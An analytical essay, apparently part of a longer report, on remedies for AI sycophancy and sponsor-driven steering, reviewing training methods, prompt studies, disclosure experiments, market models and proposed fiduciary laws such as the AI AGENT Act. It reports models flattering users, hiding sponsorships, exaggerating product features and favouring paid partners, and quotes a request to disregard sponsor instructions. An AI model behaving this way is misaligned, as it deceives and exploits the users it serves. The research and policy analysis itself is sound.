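When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies train models. Researchers have since tested changes to training and to prompts, but usually measured only the distortion they set out to reduce. Most claims about how a remedy affects the other distortion therefore rest on argument rather than measurement.

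### Giving users' ratings less weight

If raters' taste for agreement teaches an assistant to flatter, a developer can count their ratings for less. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* recommends this wherever user satisfaction conflicts with a needed correction. Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact method, which subtracts a penalty c from the reward of every answer that agrees with the user. In the earlier two-answer example, the odds of agreeing after training become

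q/(1 − q) = e^((Δ − c)/λ)

Without a penalty, a reward gap Δ of 0.24 and a λ of 0.1 produced 92% agreement. A penalty of 0.24 keeps agreement at its starting level of 50%. Half that penalty raises agreement to 77%, and twice that penalty lowers it to 8%, so training magnifies an error in the penalty just as it magnifies the raters' preference. The method also only stops preference training from adding flattery, so an assistant that already flatters after supervised fine-tuning would keep flattering.

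The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, ideally one that exempts agreement with users who are right. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to remove the bias toward agreeing with the user from five reward models, the models that score answers during preference training. They took questions that each model had judged correctly, then added a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time.

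To remove a bias, Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's average internal activity on answers with and without some trait, then subtracted the difference before the model computed its score. This reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty. Its effects on agreement were uneven, and it could not make the reward models favor agreement with mistaken users less without also weakening their preference for agreement with correct users or causing other problems. The best of the five reward models did distinguish the two cases, favoring agreement with mistaken users 24% of the time and with correct users 96% of the time, compared with 63% and 60% for the oldest. Better reward models may therefore reduce agreement with mistaken users while preserving agreement with correct ones.

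### Overcorrection

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the downside of teaching models to keep their answers when users object. They counted how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user merely objected, and how often it fixed a wrong answer when given real evidence. They then trained four small open models to resist objections.

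On a fact-checking dataset, this training made Llama 3.1 give in 32.9 percentage points less often to objections that came without evidence. But the model also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when given a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same evidence as their own view. An assistant trained this way might not correct itself when a traveler rightly says that the airline has moved a flight.

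The damage did not always occur. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training made Llama 3.1 better at both tasks. Training on both kinds of example at once also avoided the loss on the fact-checking data, but 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset did not improve in both respects.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also failed to adopt some correct answers. System prompts that warned models only about deferring to users also made them defer less to experts and textbooks.

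Models can also disagree needlessly with users. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and added a hint of the user's view. Even before any remedy was applied, when users sounded certain, Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes less than half as often to those who leaned toward yes as to those who leaned toward no. Telling models "Do not be sycophantic" helped some of them but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. It worked better to have the models first work out what they would have said if the user had leaned the other way. This nearly eliminated the bias in most models but made Haiku slightly more contrary.

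Bhalla and Gligorić's main measurements allowed only one-word answers, which may exaggerate such effects. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the measured trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes depends on how much a model may write before it answers. When a model can reason first, even an "Are you sure?" that adds no information can lead it to find its own error.

None of these experiments included a sponsor, so any effect on sponsored assistants is conjecture. An advertiser's text might have less influence on a model that has become less responsive to claims in its prompt, but the model might also ignore a user who objects to being steered.

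### The developer's standard

Giving users' ratings less weight gives more weight to the developer's own idea of a good answer, which may include the company's interests. In the hotel example, removing the incentive to please the user made the advice to the well-informed traveler worse. This argument rests on a simple formula, and none of these studies tested it by reducing the weight of users' ratings and measuring how often the assistant recommended sponsors.

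The developer's standard may still be better than the rating, because a rater judges an answer quickly, while a developer can check facts and consult specialists, such as the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 with data aimed at personal guidance and found that its rate of sycophancy in relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell in other subjects.

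But a developer can also build flattery into its standard by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested judging instructions that a model had written from a prompt that never mentioned sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training on the instructions for supportiveness produced about 6 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on instructions for its opposite. If a value as benign as supportiveness can have this effect, a value like "promotes our services" could plausibly teach an assistant to steer users, though the study did not test that.

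Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest improving the ratings instead of discarding them. A developer could recruit a more representative group of raters and rebalance the data so that agreement earns less reward where the user needs correcting. That would keep users' judgments in the training and give the developer less opportunity to substitute its own, though the developer would still decide which cases need correction.

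### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also try to correct the assistant themselves. In their May 2026 replication of the flight experiments, Maier and colleagues added one of four requests to the customer's message, each no longer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments). The system prompt still asked the model to favor sponsors. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

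| Request added by the customer | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

With the table request, the rate was at most 1% in eleven of the twelve models and 8% in the other, IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro. The study's title, *Just Ask for a Table*, overstates the table's role, since the request also told the model to choose by price. That instruction alone worked nearly as well in the open models. The table seems to have mattered more for GPT-4o, which recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time with the price instruction alone and never with the full request.

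The remedy therefore works best when users can say what they want in a few words. Someone choosing a surgeon or a pension would struggle to write an equivalent of "cheapest acceptable". The customer's message in the experiment also contained both flights. A real booking site controls which flights the assistant sees, and if it leaves out the $240 flight, a neutral table can't include it.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. They argue that a person in financial distress cannot shop around, and that only safety training can stop an assistant from recommending payday lenders to them. They did not try the table request in that experiment, so the exception is also untested. Their argument is reasonable, because a user who compared payday lenders in a table would still end up with a payday loan.

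The study didn't measure flattery. A table might reduce it by showing the 35-minute connection next to the 90-minute one. But an assistant that follows users' instructions more closely will also follow bad ones, such as a request to confirm that the 6 a.m. flight is a great pick.

### Telling the assistant to put the customer first

A deployer can give a similar instruction in the system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested three versions, which told models to act in the interest of the customer only, the company only, or both equally. Many models moved in the intended direction but stopped well short of the extreme. In all but one case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended the sponsored flight much more often, with rates that frequently exceeded 90%, even when the prompt told them to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, answering without extended reasoning, recommended the sponsored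 flight much less often under all three instructions, including the one to serve the company.

Wu and colleagues don't explain the GPT result. The models may have treated the more expensive flight as better for the customer, or the instruction may have made them give more weight to the sponsorship. Either way, an operator who added such an instruction without checking the results could have made the advice worse.

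Maier and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o, where the customer-only instruction reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. The customer's own request for a table reduced them to zero. The instruction to "act in the customer's interest" was probably less effective because it doesn't specify what that interest is, whereas "pick the cheapest acceptable flight" does.

An instruction to put the customer first could increase flattery if a model takes "the customer's interest" to mean whatever the customer seems to want. Neither study tested this. A safer instruction would specify what that interest is, for example by asking the assistant to mention a lower fare or a risky connection even if the traveler seems to have already chosen a flight.

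### Profiles and memory

Many assistants let users store personal details or remember past conversations, which should help them give advice that fits the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this information also makes them more sycophantic. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

A profile that matched the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the increase came from the match with the user, not the extra text. A long technical conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect, which suggests that developers could reduce it by keeping profiles away from questions that call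 for correction.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, report a more mixed result from nine models. Personalization generally increased emotional validation, but its other effects depended on the model's role. Personalized models challenged the user's assumptions more when they were giving advice, and gave up their positions more often when they were acting as a social peer. The studies may disagree because Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose messages that invite agreement. Personalization might therefore make a travel assistant warmer without making it less frank, as long as it acts as an adviser and not a friend.

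Personal details can also help a deployer steer users. The models in Wu and colleagues' main experiment, using only clues in the request, recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots also tailored their pitches to readers. Neither study compared an assistant with memory to one without it.

### Rating answers after their consequences are known

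A user's rating at the end of a conversation depends on what they expect to happen, and the assistant has just shaped that expectation. Suppose arriving in Denver on the 6 a.m. flight is worth 1 to the traveler, arriving on the 8 a.m. flight is worth 0.8, and missing either connection is worth −1. The true chance of making the connection is 70% on the early flight and 98% on the later one.

A flattering assistant convinces the traveler that the early flight has a 95% chance of success, so the traveler expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and rates the answer accordingly. A frank assistant persuades the traveler to take the later flight, which has an expected value of 0.98 × 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.76. The flattering assistant therefore gets higher ratings on the spot. But the early flight's true expected value is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so the frank assistant would get higher ratings if they were collected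 after the trip.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method called hindsight simulation. A simulated customer asks an assistant about products whose features only the assistant can see, then decides whether to buy one. Another model simulates the outcome, such as whether the new television has the resolution the customer needed. Only after this step, a model acting as the customer chooses between two conversations, and the developer trains the assistant on those preferences.

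Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, trained with either immediate or hindsight ratings. Utility in the table is 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature they needed. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
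| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally pleased with both assistants at first, so immediate ratings can't be used to tell them apart. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

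Training on hindsight reduced measured sycophancy only slightly. On a separate test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight 0.667. Since the training covered only shopping, even a small improvement on another task is encouraging, but it does not eliminate sycophancy.

The main experiments had no sponsor, so the effect on steering is argued rather than tested. Consider a traveler who needs a 90-minute layover and pays $430 for a flight when another suitable one costs $240. The study's measure of utility would score this purchase at 240/430, or 0.56, so training on utility itself would discourage the expensive recommendation. But the buyers in the human study learned only whether the product met their needs. A traveler who learned only that would land in Denver on time, never hear of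 the $240 fare, and give the $430 flight a good rating. Users can recognize a missed connection on their own, but someone has to show them the alternatives before they can recognize an inflated price.

Somebody also has to collect the outcomes. Real outcomes arrive late and depend partly on luck, since a storm can spoil the best itinerary. The deployer is often the only party that sees bookings, refunds and complaints, and it could define a good outcome as a completed purchase. Simulating outcomes avoids the wait and the need to follow real customers, and Liang and colleagues used simulation for all their training ratings. They argue that errors in the simulator do little harm because the assistant's answer can't influence them. That holds for random errors, but a simulator that always predicted happy passengers on the partner airline would teach the assistant to recommend that airline.

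Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, also reward results for the user, but in dealings with outsiders. They trained small models to keep a user's private information from the other side in a negotiation and to base decisions on trustworthy evidence despite manipulative content. The trained 8-billion-parameter models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less in single exchanges and were up to 29 points more accurate in their decisions. A developer could in principle treat a sponsor's instructions as manipulative content too, but this would mean training its model to resist the companies that pay to use it, which may make developers less willing to do it.

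### Written rules

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec address both distortions and forbid flattery. Anthropic is more explicit about operators, whom it prohibits from turning Claude against users' basic interests. OpenAI generally ranks a deployer's instructions above the user's, within limits that OpenAI sets. Both companies also restrict their own influence. Anthropic asks Claude to consider harm that its conduct could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice. OpenAI forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own.

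These rules don't fully settle the flight case. Neither a request to show partners first nor a $190 difference in price clearly violates a user's basic interests, so a model could recommend the $430 flight and arguably stay within the rules. Hiding the sponsorship is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's emphasis on honesty, and Claude 4.5 Opus hid it in nearly every answer that mentioned the sponsored flight. But the model almost never promoted payday lenders, as a rule protecting basic interests would require. It came out before Anthropic published the constitution, so these results are only a starting point for judging compliance with the current text.

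Evidence about flattery is more recent. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to identify requests for personal guidance in a sample of about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Another classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was evaluating its own product, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta also found very low rates of inappropriate agreement in some Claude models.

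There is less evidence about the companies' own interests. The self-promotion that Dubash and Friedler found in every provider's models conflicts with the aim of impartial advice, even if no model was pursuing revenue. Having rules also doesn't ensure that models follow them. The relationship advice Anthropic's models give improved after the company measured the problem and trained on new data, but neither company has reported similar work on sponsored recommendations.

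## Disclosure, competition and duties of loyalty

A developer that retrains its own assistant also decides which faults to look for, and it has little reason to look for faults that make it money. Outside pressure can come from rules requiring deployers to disclose conflicts of interest, competitors that users can switch to, or a legal duty to serve users. Most such proposals target commissions and self-promotion, and their effect on flattery has received much less attention.

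### Advisers who disclosed a conflict and then exaggerated

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. In theory, people who know that an adviser has a stake will discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether they discount it enough.

In their experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. For half of the advisers who earned more from high guesses, a line in bold type told the estimator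 about this conflict of interest. The table gives averages over six jars, from Cain's dissertation of the same title.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
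| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4 but widened the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' guesses by only about $2.50, so estimators did not discount enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing), or they may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say.

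The students generally undervalued the jars, which complicates the result. The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. The loss in earnings also fell just short of statistical significance. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second experiment that used houses, which participants could value more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when nobody disclosed the conflict and $255,394 when they had to disclose it themselves.

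In a 2019 replication of the house experiment, Sah again found that advice was more biased with disclosure. Neither house experiment gave much evidence that disclosure changed the clients' estimates, but in Sah's pooled data from the two, clients ended up with less money under disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to clients.

Other experiments, which Cain and Banker (2020) review in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, found that disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when clients received feedback and advisers could build reputations. Church and Kuang found less bias when clients could punish bad advice, and Sah found less when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. For example, Koch and Schmidt gave advisers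 a narrow range containing the true value, so once clients learned that value, they could tell that advice outside the range was a lie.

Cain is defending his own results here, but the distinction is useful for thinking about assistants. A traveler can catch an assistant that misstates a fare, but no one can disprove its claim that the $430 flight is comfortable and well timed. Disclosure is probably least effective against advice like this.

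A language model presumably feels no guilt that disclosure could relieve, but a deployer could still respond to disclosure as the advisers did. If a "sponsored" label reduced sales, a company that kept whichever system prompt sold the most tickets could end up with a more aggressive sales pitch. Salvi and colleagues' experiment could not detect such a response because the labeled and unlabeled chatbots had the same instructions to persuade.

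### Can a company disclose flattery?

Disclosure rules usually cover commercial ties. Genasci Smith and colleagues, for example, would require companies to reveal referral fees, affiliate relationships and revenue sharing that could influence an AI agent's decisions. When an assistant praises the 6 a.m. flight because raters liked praise, there is no such tie to reveal, so the rule would not apply to most flattery.

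A company could instead warn users that its assistant tends to agree with them. Lange argues that such warnings fail when people need them, because users forget them or assume that the present conversation is an exception. An unpublished experiment by Cain and Moore, described in Cain's dissertation, also suggests that warnings do little. They asked 112 students questions such as the size of the U.S. population and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the person suggesting the answer wanted them to guess too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. But each of the eight combinations of suggestion and warning had only about 14 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

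Lange concludes that the assistant itself has to be candid during the conversation. In the traveler's case, it has to mention the 35-minute connection, which requires changing the assistant's behavior and not just labeling it.

Disclosure could even encourage flattery. If disclosure labels reduced commission income, a deployer would depend more on subscribers who renew because they like the assistant. Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make an adviser seem more trustworthy. Cain suggests that a patient may take a doctor's disclosure of drug-company funding as a sign of openness or expertise. Nobody has tested whether training on users' ratings would teach an assistant to disclose its sponsors in a way that wins trust.

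### Competition for users who like agreement

Competition discourages steering when users can compare offers. If one travel assistant recommends the $430 flight, a competitor could find the $240 one, charge a $20 fee and leave the traveler $170 better off. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

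Competitors have less reason to stop flattering users who enjoy it. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) shows why, in a model of newspapers whose readers dislike slanted reporting but also like to see their beliefs confirmed. Suppose the traveler asks how likely they are to make the 35-minute connection. The true chance is d, the traveler believes it is b, and the assistant reports n. The traveler's satisfaction is

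V − χ(n − d)² − φ(n − b)² − P

where V is the value of having an assistant at all and P is its price. The weight χ measures the traveler's dislike of slant, and φ their dislike of contradiction. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the report that satisfies the traveler most:

n = (χd + φb) / (χ + φ)

In this model, competition lowers prices but does not make flattery less common. If the true chance is 70%, the traveler believes 90%, and the two weights are equal, the most satisfying report is 80%. A monopolist would report 80% and charge as much as the traveler would pay. Two competitors would also report 80% but would have to lower their prices. An honest competitor that reported 70% would lose the traveler unless it charged even less.

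Competition can also make the slant worse when customers disagree. Suppose travelers' beliefs are spread evenly between 50% and 90%. A monopolist that gave everyone the same report and wanted to keep every customer would report the true 70%. Two competitors would move apart to avoid competing so hard on price. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's solution, each slants its reports toward a belief more extreme than any customer's. Here those beliefs are 40% and 100%, and the resulting reports are 55% and 85%. Someone who consulted both could average them and get 70%.

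That last protection may not apply to assistants, because an assistant can give each user a different answer. Both companies' assistants could tell the confident traveler 80%, and the second assistant's answer would then seem to confirm the first.

These results depend on the assumption that people value confirmation for its own sake. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro assume instead that people want accuracy but have trouble judging who provides it. Suppose a traveler thinks there is an 80% chance that the connection is long enough. They also think the assistant is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or to be guessing at random. If the assistant says the connection is long enough, Bayes' rule raises the traveler's confidence that it is an expert from 50% to 62%. If it says the connection is too short, their confidence falls to 29%. An assistant can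 therefore seem more competent by agreeing, even to a user who takes no pleasure in agreement.

This reverses if the traveler later learns that the connection was too short. Their confidence in an assistant that warned them then rises to 67%, and their confidence in one that reassured them falls to zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that competition can reduce bias because independent outlets give people more ways to discover errors. On this view, competition should discourage flattery about flights, where the outcome is soon obvious, more than flattery about a quarrel with a friend, where the user may never learn who was right.

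However, a better alternative can also make the advice worse. In Che and colleagues' hotel example, the traveler did worse when the cousin's spare room was more appealing, because the adviser then pandered. A competing assistant could have the same effect.

There is little evidence from AI companies about the effects of competition. Sam Altman asked for better use of user signals in his "code red" memo, written while OpenAI was under pressure from Google. One memo cannot establish a general pattern, but it fits the concern that companies compete by training on whatever users reward.

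### Lange's four duties

A duty of loyalty would make a company responsible for the quality of its advice even if users could not detect a problem or find a better assistant. Lange derives this duty and three others from fiduciary law, which governs people, such as trustees, who exercise power over someone else's interests. The examples in the last column apply his definitions to the travel assistant.

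| Duty | What it requires | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not subordinating the user's interests to the company's or a third party's | Favoring the $430 flight for its commission |
| Care | Making competent decisions and looking for harms the company could detect | Never checking how often travelers miss the connections that the assistant praised |
| Good faith | Using control over the assistant only for purposes consistent with what users reasonably expect | Redesigning the assistant around the company's own view of how people ought to travel |
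| Candour | Telling users the material facts at the start and when they change | Adding a sponsor without telling existing users |

Lange argues that companies take on these duties by designing assistants that seem to act for the user and invite reliance. The duties fall on whoever controls the relevant decision, so the travel company would be responsible for its system prompt and the developer for the model's training.

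A duty of loyalty also requires a company to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must prevent the conflict from influencing decisions that affect users. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. The travel company could eliminate its conflict by charging every airline the same flat fee, or by charging travelers instead of airlines.

Engagement is harder to deal with. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but if a developer trains an assistant to retain users, that goal shapes the advice itself. Lange holds that if a company cannot separate retention from advice, it has to stop training for retention. When flattery comes only from raters' preferences, the company has no competing interest, so its main duty is care, which still requires it to look for the problem.

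Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a narrower duty that would apply only when an AI agent acts for a user with delegated authority, starting in regulated fields such as health care and finance. Besides requiring disclosure, it would forbid companies to steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm those users. It would also limit the use of personal data and require consent before certain high-stakes actions. An assistant that books the $430 flight could breach this duty, but probably not one that only praises the 6 a.m. flight and leaves the traveler to book it.

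### The AI AGENT Act

On June 29, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) released a draft U.S. Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, that combines a duty of loyalty with measures to increase competition. It would require platforms with more than 50 million U.S. customers to let people use AI agents of their choice, and the companies that provide those agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An agent could not act in ways that "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Users could not waive these protections, even by agreeing to terms of service.

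The draft's wording leaves a gap because it defines the agent as software, while a commission benefits the company that provides the software. However, the draft does require providers to take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, and a regulator would probably read the clause as covering the company's gain. Genasci Smith and colleagues avoid the problem by placing the duty directly on developers and deployers.

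Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyzed it that month. Genasci Smith and colleagues nevertheless call it a discussion draft in their August brief. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

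Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to strain businesses built on advertising and user profiling, and to push them toward subscriptions or flat fees. This shift would remove some reasons to steer users, but a company that depends on renewals can still profit from flattering them.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

In an earlier version of this idea, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online platforms owe users duties like those doctors and lawyers owe. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company whose income depends on holding users' attention cannot also be loyal to those users. They doubted that anyone could enforce such a duty across so many users. They also feared that the reassuring label "fiduciary"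 would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking companies up or restricting their business models.

Genasci Smith and colleagues answer the first objection by pointing to health care and finance, where companies have shareholders but also owe duties to patients and clients that sometimes take priority. This is a good answer for commissions, which a company can give up without changing the rest of its product. It is weaker for an assistant trained to retain users. Lange partly concedes this in his order of remedies, under which such a company would stop the training if it could not neutralize the conflict.

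Enforcement is a serious problem because a traveler who overpays by $190 may never find out, and would be unlikely to sue over it. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough. They want Congress to make companies report harmful incidents to the FTC, and call for digital identifiers that tie an agent's actions to the company responsible. The Senate draft would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, which would make many small harms expensive for the company.

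The worry about distraction applies less to current proposals. Lange means his account to complement regulation and competition policy, and Warner's bill would open platforms to competing agents. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, recommends both fiduciary duties and more competition. But Lange admits that companies could adopt the procedures he recommends, claim to have complied, and leave the conflict in place.

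### Caution, deference or paternalism

Suppose the traveler tells the assistant to book the 6 a.m. flight. Under the Senate draft, booking it might cause foreseeable harm, while refusing would go against the traveler's directions. The sensible course is to mention the short connection and book the flight if the traveler still wants it. A company worried about penalties might require confirmation at every step. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require consent only for certain high-stakes actions, because requiring it everywhere would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

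Deferring to users would also give a deployer a good legal defense. Goodman (2026) notes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that an agent has to infer what its user wants, and that a plausible mistake may be hard to distinguish from favoring the company. A deployer could protect itself by getting users to state their wishes, following them closely and keeping a record. An assistant trained this way might steer users less, but it might also agree even more readily when a user calls a 6 a.m. flight a great choice.

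A duty to serve users' interests could also encourage a company to override their wishes. Lange uses good faith to limit this. He imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users, even though it expects engagement to fall. The developer announces and explains the change, but Lange still finds a breach, because people who had come to rely on the earlier assistant never authorized the company to impose its own view of what is good for them.

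This sounds much like an update that reduces sycophancy. Lange's other duties favor such an update, since he considers flattery a breach of candour and considers a company disloyal if it keeps flattery for engagement. But when a company bases a change on its own view of users' welfare, good faith would require a stronger justification and, where possible, an option to keep the old behavior. A company could reconcile these duties by letting users choose a warmer or cooler tone while still telling everyone about the short connection.

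A company's response would probably depend on what regulators could check. Bookings leave a record of instructions, prices and commissions, so a duty of loyalty would probably make deployers more cautious and deferential about purchases. Paternalism seems more likely in emotional support, where users may give no clear instructions and regulators would look for signs of harm. No study has tested either prediction yet.

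### Separating revenue from model behavior

One way to neutralize a conflict of interest is to separate the people responsible for revenue from those who decide how the assistant behaves. There is a precedent in accounting. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, which gave them a reason to be lenient with clients who bought both. Loewenstein and colleagues note that regulatory action later led firms to separate the two functions.

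Lange recommends a similar separation for AI companies, along with independent reviews of training, records of the reasons for each decision, and named people accountable for it. Under this separation, the travel company's sales team could no longer choose system prompts based on how many partner tickets they sold. The team in charge of the assistant's behavior could compare flight recommendations without knowing which airlines paid commissions.

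Separating the teams works only if the second team can block a release. OpenAI's team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the flattering HH version of GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. A chief executive in charge of both teams can also put growth first.

Even a fully independent team would inherit the model's training data. Preference training can magnify raters' slight preference for agreement even when no sales team is involved. A team that judged its own work by user satisfaction might even select more flattering versions. To remove the flattery, it would have to change the examples, the ratings or the reward, and then check whether users were better off. OLMo 3 learned to flatter users even though its developer is a nonprofit.
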